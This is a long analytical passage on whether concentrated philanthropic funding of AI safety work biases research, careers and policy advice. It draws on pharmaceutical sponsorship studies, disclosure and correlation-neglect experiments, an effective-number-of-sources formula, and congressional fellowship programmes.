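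### Choosing which questions get money

A funder can change what policymakers hear without influencing researchers' conclusions, by paying for work on some questions and not others. The number of papers on a topic would rise a year or two after the donor opened a programme and fall after it closed, but funded and unfunded researchers who studied the same question would still reach similar answers. The literature as a whole could therefore be lopsided even if every paper were accurate.

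Agenda-setting by companies was the most common worry among the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and influence over academic research came up in 10. Universities lack the computing power to study large models, so their researchers often work with companies and may end up doing research that is mainly useful to those companies. These counts measure what worried the experts, and some of their answers were probably prompted by a table of possible channels of influence that the interviewers showed them. Most of the experts did not think that companies had yet captured US policy on AI.

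Effective altruist donors have openly tried to redirect research. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on more than 200 interviews about tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. Specialists had coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" to draw money to illnesses that received less than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Max Dalton, later the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, put those three back into the category for his calculations because he judged them underfunded too. One interviewee wondered how far "a smart but non-expert person" could get by reading. The study is good evidence of what the funders wanted, but it did not measure whether research in any of the three fields changed as a result. It also found that people inside the movement disagreed about what philanthropy should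 do.

A disputed example from AI safety is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal parts how it produces its answers. The field became very popular with young researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who have written about the boom, gave more mundane reasons: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza." In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind, which does not need grants, announced that it was pulling back from some of this work. That is weak evidence that the field received more funding than its prospects justified, since researchers also crowd into a topic when it looks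 exciting.

Medicine has measured the effect of sponsors much more carefully. Most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and others, pooled 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. It gives its findings as risk ratios, which here means the share of company-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so 1 means no difference.

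| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Results on harms are favourable | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

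If half of the other trials favoured the drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of sponsored trials did. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is wide enough that sponsorship could make favourable results either rarer or much more common.

Sponsored trials did as well as others on the standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug. The tilt must come from something the checks do not cover. A company might choose a question that favors its drug, such as how it compares with a weak rival. It might also mainly test drugs it has good reason to think will work, in which case some of the 1.27 would not be bias. That would not explain the 0.83, because a good drug should not make a study's conclusions differ from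 its results.

Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. But in animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, effects were larger when industry did not fund the work, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The industry-funded studies still drew conclusions favouring the drug more often, in 18 of 19 cases against 21 of 28 for the others, though a gap that size in so few studies could be chance.

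These ratios apply best to AI companies that fund research on their own products. Coefficient sells nothing, and its main stakes in a grantee's findings are its beliefs about risk and its donors' holding in Anthropic. No one has the data to calculate a ratio comparable to the 1.27 for think tanks, because they rarely answer the same question in the same way and their papers seldom separate results from conclusions.

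### Careers that run through one network

A student who worries about AI can join a campus reading group, take an online course, get advice from a careers charity and win a place on a training programme. They may then get a small grant and, after that, a job at a nonprofit or an AI company. The same few donors fund much of that path. Applications to MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

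The defence that a donor merely funds people who already agree with it is weaker if the donor also paid for the course on which they came to agree, because it may have persuaded them several years before the grant. Comparing each grantee's views before and after a first grant would miss this. A fairer test would track people admitted to a training programme and applicants who narrowly missed out, and see whether the two groups' views grew apart.

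Hiring acquaintances makes the network more closed, even if nobody intends to keep dissenters out. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger has to be vetted, while someone he knows is "just so much easier". Staff also move between funders, research groups and government. The evaluator METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR has hired former Coefficient and Longview staff. In education, Cody reports that former Gates staff took senior posts in the Obama administration's Education Department.

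Public CVs would be enough to measure what share of a field's staff came through a few programmes. It is much harder to establish whether the network also filters out people who disagree, because someone who never got an interview leaves no record. Small, close-knit fields hire through personal networks even when they have many funders, so finding many former colleagues across a field's organisations is poor evidence about the donor in particular.

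### Grantees who need the next grant

A grantee who expects to apply again in two years may drop a criticism without being asked. The best outward sign of this would be that criticism of the funder came mostly from people whose grants had ended, former staff, or groups with several other donors. Successive drafts of the same report would also get milder while the data stayed the same.

AI companies provide the clearest account of how such anticipation works. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers who doubted that a paper would get clearance asked themselves, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" This is an anonymous account of an employer, which has far more control over its staff than a foundation has over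 a grantee. But researchers could reason the same way about any funder whose approval matters to them, and no one can count the papers they decide not to write.

Evidence about donors is thinner. Campos and Schiff argue that friendships and financial ties between the AI safety sector and the leaders of AI companies may limit how far the sector's core organisations can fund work the companies would find hostile. They give no example of a refused grant, so this is only a reasonable suspicion.

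Some grantees do contradict their funder in public. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, yet its article on insularity says that a small, homogeneous community is driving much of society's preparation for advanced AI. The article names Coefficient as a central part of that community and reports that one of Coefficient's senior advisers is married to Christiano. Open Philanthropy's money helped sustain the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for years, while MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a halt to advanced AI development and rejected the bet, popular at Open Philanthropy, that safety researchers could work with the leading companies as AI progressed gradually.

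Even Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI split the sector. Critics argued that it had sped up a dangerous race. Moskovitz and others answered that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

These quarrels count against the idea that grantees simply repeat the donor's views, but they are mostly about strategy. Transformer, MIRI and both sides of the OpenAI dispute all accept that advanced AI could do severe harm. Stronger evidence of independence would be a grantee that investigated this premise, published a finding that the severe risks were small, and then had its grant renewed. The renewal decision is more informative than the publication, because a group may publish such a finding once and then lose its funding.

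### Shared offices, words and forecasts

The people who fund AI safety work and the people who do it often work in the same few buildings in a few cities, including Berkeley and San Francisco. According to Transformer, many of them also live together, date each other and discuss unfinished work on the same web forum, LessWrong. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people only once existing members trust them, even if they do alignment research for a living. Sharing work informally has advantages in a fast-moving field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, says that even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years elsewhere.

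Grantees who share spaces also come to share a vocabulary. Campos and Schiff trace the field's use of "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) to early work at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and note that these ideas have since reached government. Such terms save time but carry assumptions. Someone who describes a problem as one of alignment has already located it in the system's goals, when it might lie in the incentives of the company selling the system. Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange proposed that funded research gains influence by supplying new concepts and the language for policy responses. A foundation paid for their test of this idea, according to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Financing the Policy Discourse*.

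Shared language alone is weak evidence of a funder's influence. Galey-Horn and colleagues note that once a few important speakers take up an idea, others tend to support it, and that almost everyone in a policy debate ends up connected to everyone else by at least one shared idea. Both would happen even if the groups had a hundred donors. The same unusual number or the same mistake in several groups' papers would be stronger evidence.

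A team quoted by Transformer fears that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, may be repeating a mistake from experiments on ape language about 50 years ago, when researchers who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the apes did. The team noted that a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the papers on scheming, and that many of them already expected very powerful AI soon. The team took the danger of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments. If the team is right about the risk of bias, several groups could report the same false alarm without copying one another.

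### What agreement among grantees is worth

Statistics offers a way to say how much ten agreeing sources are worth if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n sources each estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a rule, and that each estimate is the truth plus an error. Every error has the same variance, σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances of σ², and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so

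Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If k sources were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information as the correlated group:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten sources and r = 0.5, k is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. If the ten instead form two groups of five, with the same correlation inside each group, k is 5/3 for each group. Because the groups' errors are unrelated, the two values add up to 10/3, or about 3.3.

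| Correlation r | Ten sources in one group | Two unrelated groups of five | Limit for one group of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. When r is positive, each error can be thought of as the sum of a part the whole group shares and a part specific to the source. Averaging cancels the source-specific parts but not the shared part, however many sources join. At r = 0.5, going from ten grantees to twenty raises the effective number only from 1.82 to 1.90. Adding one fully independent source to the original ten raises it to about 2.8, provided that the reader gives that source its proper weight instead of counting it equally with each of the ten.

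The sources may still be right. The formula gives how much their agreement should reassure a reader, and it applies equally to critics of AI safety who share a backer. Companies and their trade associations are an obvious case. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that larger companies may have more control over what an association decides, and one called the appearance of industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence. A regulator could easily mistake a company and its association for independent sources, because their comments can look quite different. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on federal AI proposals and found that, in comments of equal length, trade associations cited more than twice as many government documents and more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did.

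### Estimating the correlation

A common funder is only a reason to suspect that r, the correlation between sources' errors, is high. Two grantees of the same funder might use different methods and make unrelated mistakes, while two groups with different funders might make the same mistake because they rely on the same flawed dataset. Agreement doesn't prove that r is high either, because sources that are all correct agree without having any errors to correlate.

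Measuring r directly requires questions whose answers are now known, such as what a rule cost, when a model reached some level of skill, or whether a bill passed. A researcher would record the gap between each source's prediction and the outcome on every question, then calculate the correlation between each pair of sources' gaps. The average correlation estimates r. The whole profession would share some errors, because events can surprise everyone, so the researcher would compare r among one funder's grantees with r between those grantees and outsiders. If the first is 0.5 and the second 0.4, the funder's network explains little of the correlation among its grantees.

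The estimate would be rough. With 30 questions and a measured correlation of 0.5 between two sources, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. If the same correlation held between every pair of the ten sources, the effective number of sources could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.0. Averaging over many pairs would narrow the range somewhat. The Gates-funded witnesses provide only one resolved question, the effect of the evaluation reforms, and nobody can calculate a correlation from one outcome.

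Citations are easier to collect than predictions but are a cruder measure. Tran and colleagues used language models to extract the sources cited in each comment and matched them to databases of research. The same method could be used to count how many references two think tanks share. They cite earlier work on congressional committees and on think tanks aligned with each party, in which only 5 percent of the cited papers were cited by both sides. They also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 percent of these self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Think tanks that share references rely on some of the same sources, but this leads to shared errors only when those sources are wrong.

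The correlation between grantees' estimates would depend on the subject. Among ten grantees of one donor, it might be near 0.9 for when AI will match human experts, because they read the same forecasts, and near zero for the cost of running a licensing office, because each did its own calculations.

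## How people judge a source once they know who funds it

Lawmakers and journalists are more likely to look up who paid for a report, and trust it a little less as a result, than to estimate how closely the errors of ten grantees are correlated. Experiments in medicine, psychology and economics have found that people discount a funded source heavily in some settings and hardly at all in others.

### Doctors and drug-company money

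In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on how doctors judge company-funded research. Science-Based Medicine, a blog about medical evidence, quotes the paper at length. The researchers wrote 27 abstracts (short summaries) of trials of three invented drugs, for angina, diabetes and abnormal cholesterol. The trials had high, medium or low rigour. The abstracts either mentioned no funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or named a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. Of the 503 American internists invited, 269 took part. Each read three abstracts, each with a different level of rigour and a different kind of funding line.

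The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones, but they marked down company-funded trials at every level of rigour. Their odds of calling a company-funded trial highly rigorous were 0.63 times their odds for a trial that mentioned no funder (95 percent interval 0.46 to 0.87). The ratio was 0.71 for confidence in the results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe the drug. MDedge, a medical news site, misread the last odds ratio as "32% less likely". If half of the doctors would prescribe after a trial with no stated funder, a ratio of 0.68 means that about 40 percent would do so after a company-funded one, a drop of about a fifth.

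NEJM's editor, Drazen, argued that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) makes the opposing case that a company can bias a trial while its design still looks sound, for example by never publishing the bad results. Cochrane found that sponsored trials pass the standard quality checks but still favour the sponsor more often than other trials do, which supports the skeptical doctors.

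It also gives a rough idea of how large the discount should be. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and an independent trial favours it 80 percent of the time if it works and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. A favourable result raises the chance that the drug works from 50 to 80 percent. Sponsored trials give favourable results 1.27 times as often as independent ones, which here means 63.5 percent of the time instead of 50. If all of that difference is bias, sponsors are turning 27 percent of the unfavourable results into favourable ones, whether or not the drug works. A favourable result from a sponsored trial would therefore raise the chance that the drug works to about 67 percent instead of 80.

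The doctors were also about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after one funded by the NIH. The match is partly coincidence, because willingness to prescribe is not a probability and some of the 1.27 may not reflect bias, but it is still hard to call the doctors irrational.

Two European experiments found much smaller effects. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials whose conclusions all favoured the drug. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract and rated their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10. Naming the funder changed the average rating by +0.2 (interval −0.6 to 1.0), and naming both the funder and the authors' financial ties changed it by −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.4). The experiment could detect only a large effect,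 so a drop of a full point remains possible.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a similar trial with 393 Dutch psychiatrists, who gave abstracts an average credibility rating of 4.64 with a line disclosing industry funding and 4.76 without it. The direction of the result mattered much more, with abstracts reporting a negative result averaging 5.10 and those reporting a positive one 4.29. Psychiatrists may already assume that a company paid for any drug trial with a positive result, in which case a funding line adds little.

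The design of the American experiment may also explain some of the difference. Each American doctor read all three kinds of funding line, which invited comparison. Their invitation described research on prescribing decisions, but according to the NEJM post, they knew the study was about disclosure. The French doctors each saw a single abstract and did not know that other versions existed. A congressional aide reading a single think tank report is in much the same position as the French doctors.

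### Profit and causes

Doctors have read a lot of research and heard plenty about drug companies. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) instead tested ordinary Americans recruited online. In the first experiment, 526 people read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats are harmful. Each person saw one of the 15 possible combinations of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. In the second experiment, 627 people read about a study of possible health benefits from genetically modified grains, with the Food and Drug Administration as the government partner.

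Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how fair they expected the research to be, for example whether the partners would hide findings that did not support them. The table shows the average change in that rating when the team included a partner.

| Partner | Trans fats | Modified grains |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| Purdue University | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
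| Government agency | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | +0.41 | +0.27 |

Adding respectable partners only partly offset the effect of Kellogg's involvement. In the trans fats experiment, Kellogg's scored 3.64 on its own and 4.56 with the three other partners, while those three scored 5.29 without Kellogg's. People who expected less fairness were also less willing to change their diet because of the results or to say that government should pay attention to them. In a third experiment, Besley and colleagues asked 222 people to describe a partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. Among those whose partnership included Kellogg's, 77 percent made a negative comment, compared with 28 percent of the rest.

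The researchers kept only people who could correctly identify the partners they had read about, so these are the reactions of readers who noticed the partners. Many readers of a real report never look at the funding statement. The participants were also judging a plan, so they had no results to weigh against their suspicion.

The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns for policies, yet its presence still made the research look fairer. Other work also suggests that the public is fairly tolerant of advocacy. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to urging a specific policy. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six posts did not harm Wilson's credibility. The exception was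 a post calling for more nuclear power plants, which suggests that readers were reacting to that policy rather than to advocacy itself.

Kotcher told The Scientist that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in some kinds of advocacy. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a green light. A later survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany, described in Scientific American by one of its authors, found that most wanted climate scientists to be politically engaged. People's stated preferences are weaker evidence than their ratings of a scientist who has just engaged politically.

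These results are limited evidence that a source would lose less trust by taking money from a philanthropist with a cause than from an AI company. Besley's team had picked organisations that students viewed favourably in an earlier test, and the name "Union of Concerned Scientists" may have made people think of scientists before campaigners. Kotcher varied what Wilson advocated but not who paid him. Coefficient's main donors also hold shares in Anthropic, and participants who distrusted Kellogg's often cited a "vested interest". Readers will probably react differently to learning that a foundation worried about AI risk paid for a report than to learning that an Anthropic shareholder did, though both descriptions can be true of the same grant.

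### What disclosure does to the adviser

All of these experiments held the text constant, but in practice a writer who knows that readers will see a disclosure may write differently. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers whose conflict of interest is disclosed may give more biased advice. They can feel that the warning has freed them to push harder ("moral licensing"), and they can exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. Their listeners do discount the advice, but generally by too little. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both motives in further experiments.

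A made-up example shows how disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off. A jar of coins is worth $20, and an adviser earns more if the listener overestimates it. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the listener, suspecting nothing, guesses $24. With disclosure, the adviser says $30, and the listener takes off $4 and guesses $26. She is more suspicious, but her error has grown from $4 to $6. To guess more accurately than she did without disclosure, she would have had to take off more than $6.

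In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker acknowledge that laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure works. They argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most think tank analysts believe what they write, so if Cain and Banker are right, a funding statement would protect readers less than the more encouraging experiments suggest.

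Analysts also have reputations to protect, unlike advisers in one-off experiments. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations too. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A think tank that wants the same committee to consult it again next year has some reason not to exaggerate. It has less reason if the committee never learns whether the estimate was right, and estimates about AI often take years to check.

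### Counting the same information twice

A funding statement on one report gives no information about the other reports a reader has seen. *Correlation neglect* is economists' term for treating information as independent when it shares a source. Suppose four analysts separately estimate the cost of a rule. Analyst A gets $90 million, and B, C and D each get $30 million, so the average is $45 million. But before they publish, B, C and D each average their own figure with A's. A Senate office then reads one estimate of $90 million and three of $60 million. If it treats them as independent and averages them, it gets $67.5 million, because A's figure is in all four reports.

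An office that understood what had happened could work out the original figures and get back to $45 million. A simple measure of correlation neglect is the number χ (chi) in

belief = (1 − χ) × correct answer + χ × naive answer

A reader with χ = 0 makes no mistake, and a reader with χ = 1 counts A's figure every time it appears. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured χ by paying people to estimate quantities from several messages. The median χ, given in their appendix, was 0.68 among 47 people whose messages overlapped and 0.05 among 47 whose messages did not. An office with a χ of 0.68 would put the cost of the rule at about $60 million.

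Raising the stakes hardly helped, as the median only fell to 0.65 when average earnings almost doubled. Simplifying the problem did help, and the median in the simplest version was zero, although individuals still varied widely. Most people could do the arithmetic but approached the problem the wrong way, and drawing their attention to the underlying independent signals changed their answers a great deal, according to the paper's abstract. For busy readers, a sentence explaining that three reports rely on the same estimate might therefore correct most of the error.

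Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice when several news articles rely on the same source. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, but with all four optimistic articles citing the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the first group was 15 points more confident of improvement than the third, and the second group was 13 points more confident than the third.

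Readers may have assumed that four journalists all chose the same expert because he was the best. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the articles with essays on a Swedish tax by students who could not have checked the claims. Confidence rose by 12 points with separate sources and 11 with the repeated source. In the third, the researchers told people to pay attention to the sources and asked them to recall the sources before giving an opinion. Confidence rose by 14 points with separate sources and 11 with the repeated source. In the fourth, half of the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable than one source cited repeatedly. Among that half, the repeated source still raised confidence by 14 points, compared with 20 for separate sources.

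The difference was not statistically significant in any of the four experiments, but it always favoured the separate sources, by 2, 1, 3 and 6 points. With about 80 people in each group, or about half that in the fourth experiment's subgroup, a small difference is easy to miss. It is therefore safer to say that people barely adjust than that they can't tell the difference. They adjusted much better in a fifth experiment, about whether a bear had appeared on a school campus. Confidence rose by 23 points with several witnesses, but by only 4 with several reports of one witness's story. People seem to understand that someone repeating a witness's story hasn't seen the bear, but they don't apply the same reasoning to economic forecasts. Claims about what AI will do in five years are much more like those forecasts.

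Later work is a little more favourable to readers. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. After four supportive posts, it made little difference whether the posts cited the same expert or different ones. By ten, confidence had levelled off among people who saw the same expert but kept rising among those who saw different ones. The pattern held in an experiment with 132 people and in another with 146, where the posts opposed the crops. Connor Desai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alister and others in which only 23 percent of participants consistently preferred independent experts. In *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, published by Open Forum, Connor Desai reports that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used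 evidence to reach their conclusions.

None of these experiments tested a shared funder. Participants saw the same expert or the same signal several times, which is a more complete overlap than two research groups sharing a donor. Readers who don't notice that every article names the same expert are unlikely to notice a common donor named only on each group's website.

### When a shared funder comes to light

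A reader who doesn't know that ten grantees share a funder is likely to count them as ten sources. Once she finds out, she may count them as one or ignore them. The right number, called the *effective number of sources*, usually lies in between. Suppose ten grantees' estimates of a rule's cost average $80 million, and one unconnected analyst estimates $40 million. All 11 estimates are individually equally reliable, and the analyst's error is independent of the grantees' errors. The best estimate then weights the grantees' average by their effective number of sources and the analyst's figure by 1.

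| How the reader treats the ten grantees | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As ten independent sources | 10 | $76 million |
| Correctly, if their errors have a correlation of 0.25 | 3.1 | $70 million |
| Correctly, if their errors have a correlation of 0.9 | 1.1 | $61 million |
| As one source | 1 | $60 million |
| As worthless | 0 | $40 million |

If the correlation is 0.25, a reader who doesn't know about the funder is off by $6 million, and one who knows and throws out all ten reports is off by $30 million. At 0.9, those errors are about $15 million and $21 million. Treating the ten reports as a single source gives an estimate that is almost exactly right at 0.9 and about $10 million too low at 0.25. Telling readers only that the reports share a funder can therefore make their estimates worse. If the funder also picked the grantees for a view that pushes their estimates up, the reader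 should lower the grantees' average before weighting it.

The evidence for overcounting is stronger than the evidence for overdiscounting. In the studies by Enke and Zimmermann and by Yousif's team, the researchers knew the right answer, or at least which groups had equally good information, so they could measure the error directly. Besley and colleagues measured how fair people expected research to be but had no correct rating to compare this with. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people discount too little.

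The participants' tasks may help explain why these results differ. People who rate a source in the abstract can be harsh because their rating has no consequences for them. People who need a number tend to start from the one they have, even if they distrust the person who supplied it. Similarly, Hovland and Weiss's students lost their distrust of *Pravda* within weeks but kept some of what they had read. A staffer might therefore describe a think tank as compromised and still put its figure in a memo.

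### Party and trust in experts

Policymakers may react to a funder differently from the public, and Republicans differently from Democrats. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) examined about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-controlled committees, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science about 196 more times over the next two-year Congress.

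The papers that the two sides cite overlap by only about 5 percent, partly because a paper cited only once can't be cited by both. But among papers cited at least twice in committee documents, both parties had cited only 31 percent, compared with about 59 percent expected by chance. Different priorities explain part of this gap, but it remains when the documents have almost identical titles. Furnas and colleagues compare two papers on the minimum wage, one by the left-leaning Urban Institute and the other by the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. The two papers cite 62 studies in total, and only one appears in both.

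Furnas, LaPira and Wang also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and political journalists. Among the Democrats surveyed, 96 percent trusted scientists at least partly to create knowledge that is "unbiased and accurate", and 44 percent trusted them completely. Among the Republicans, the figures were 64 and 10 percent. About 61 percent of the Democrats and 23 percent of the Republicans called the National Academies, which advise the government on science, "very trustworthy" on public policy. In both parties, the people surveyed trusted scientists more than ordinary voters of their own party did, so polls of the public are a poor guide to staffers' views.

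Low trust among Republicans does not mean they use less evidence. A preliminary check of hearing witnesses gave no sign that Republicans rely more on people from outside universities and research. Scientists are mostly Democrats and may do more research on questions that interest Democrats, which would give Republicans less to cite.

This study is a good one on which readers can test their principles about funding. Its funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, but also two progressive groups, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress. It appeared in *Science*, whose publisher is one of the two organisations the survey asked people to rate. A Republican aide could reasonably want someone else to repeat the survey, but would have less reason to doubt the citation counts, because the researchers published their data and code.

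Partisan distrust also makes complaints about AI safety funding harder to interpret. If a Republican office rejects a report by a group that Coefficient supports, the reason could be the donor, the group's policy views or a general distrust of academic experts, and removing the donor would address only the first of these.

### How to test this on AI policy

None of the experiments described here varied who funded information about AI, and none used legislators, congressional staff or journalists as subjects. Applying their results to a Senate office means assuming that staff would respond as the internists, online volunteers or students did. A direct test would be fairly simple to design.

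Researchers would recruit congressional staff and policy reporters and give each person a one-page memo estimating what an obscure past technology rule cost companies in its first year. The rule's real cost would be on record. The memo would name an AI company, Coefficient Giving, a government agency or nobody as its funder, and would describe either a careful or a sloppy method. Participants would give their own estimate in dollars, then rate the memo's quality and neutrality separately. The known cost matters most because it would let researchers see whether naming the funder made estimates more accurate or only made people more suspicious.

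A second stage would test whether people overcount sources that agree. Participants would read three memos that agree and one that disagrees. Some would be told that the three had the same funder, others that each had a different funder, and others nothing about funding. The researchers would write the three memos so that their errors had a known correlation, which would let them calculate how much weight the three deserved and compare it with the weight participants gave them.

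The main obstacle is finding enough people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two funders, the researchers would need about 175 people for each of the four funders, or 700 in total. Furnas and colleagues reached 3,500 people, but they were spread over at least eight kinds of job. Asking each participant to read several memos would reduce the number needed, but it would make the funding line conspicuous, as it probably did for the American internists. A sensible compromise would be to analyse judgments of the first memo separately and use the later ones only to see how much direct comparison changes people's judgments.

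The researchers should also compare Republicans with Democrats. If Republicans marked down every memo by the same amount regardless of funder, they would not be objecting to the donor. If naming Coefficient lowered the neutrality ratings but did not change the dollar estimates, the funding would be hurting the group's reputation without changing what people believe about the rule.

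## Lawmakers: funded fellows, think tanks and testimony

Nobody has tested those memos on congressional staff, but Congress went through a cruder version of the experiment in 2023, when lawmakers learned from news reports who was paying for some of their advice. In October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* named lawmakers whose offices had advisers paid with Open Philanthropy's money. Two months later, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank with grants from the same funder, had helped write a presidential order on AI. Some of the lawmakers' responses are on record.

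### How a fellow gets into a congressional office

A congressional fellow works in a member's or committee's office, usually for a year or two, while an outside organisation pays the salary. Critics of AI safety funding most often mention the programme run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon chooses the fellows, most of whom have a background in AI or biotechnology, and trains them part-time for about ten weeks. The fellows then talk to possible hosts, and Horizon funds the placement if a fellow and a host choose each other. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates. Zwetsloot said he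 did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later turn down a government salary.

A lawmaker's office gets a specialist fellow at no cost and assigns the fellow's work, which can be the same work its own aides do. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and educating members about technology.

According to Politico, the legal basis for the funded fellows is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily for the government. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, described the Act more narrowly, as a way for outside organisations to place employees at federal agencies. A senator's office is not an agency, so the fellows in Congress probably depend mostly on House and Senate ethics rules. Placements in agencies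 are hard for outsiders to track because agencies do not have to report them to the government's central personnel office.

Horizon began as an Open Philanthropy project. Zwetsloot had no registered charity in 2022, so Open Philanthropy housed the programme and paid almost $3 million for the first group of fellows. He says he ran it independently and always planned to make it a separate organisation with several funders.

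### The case against Horizon

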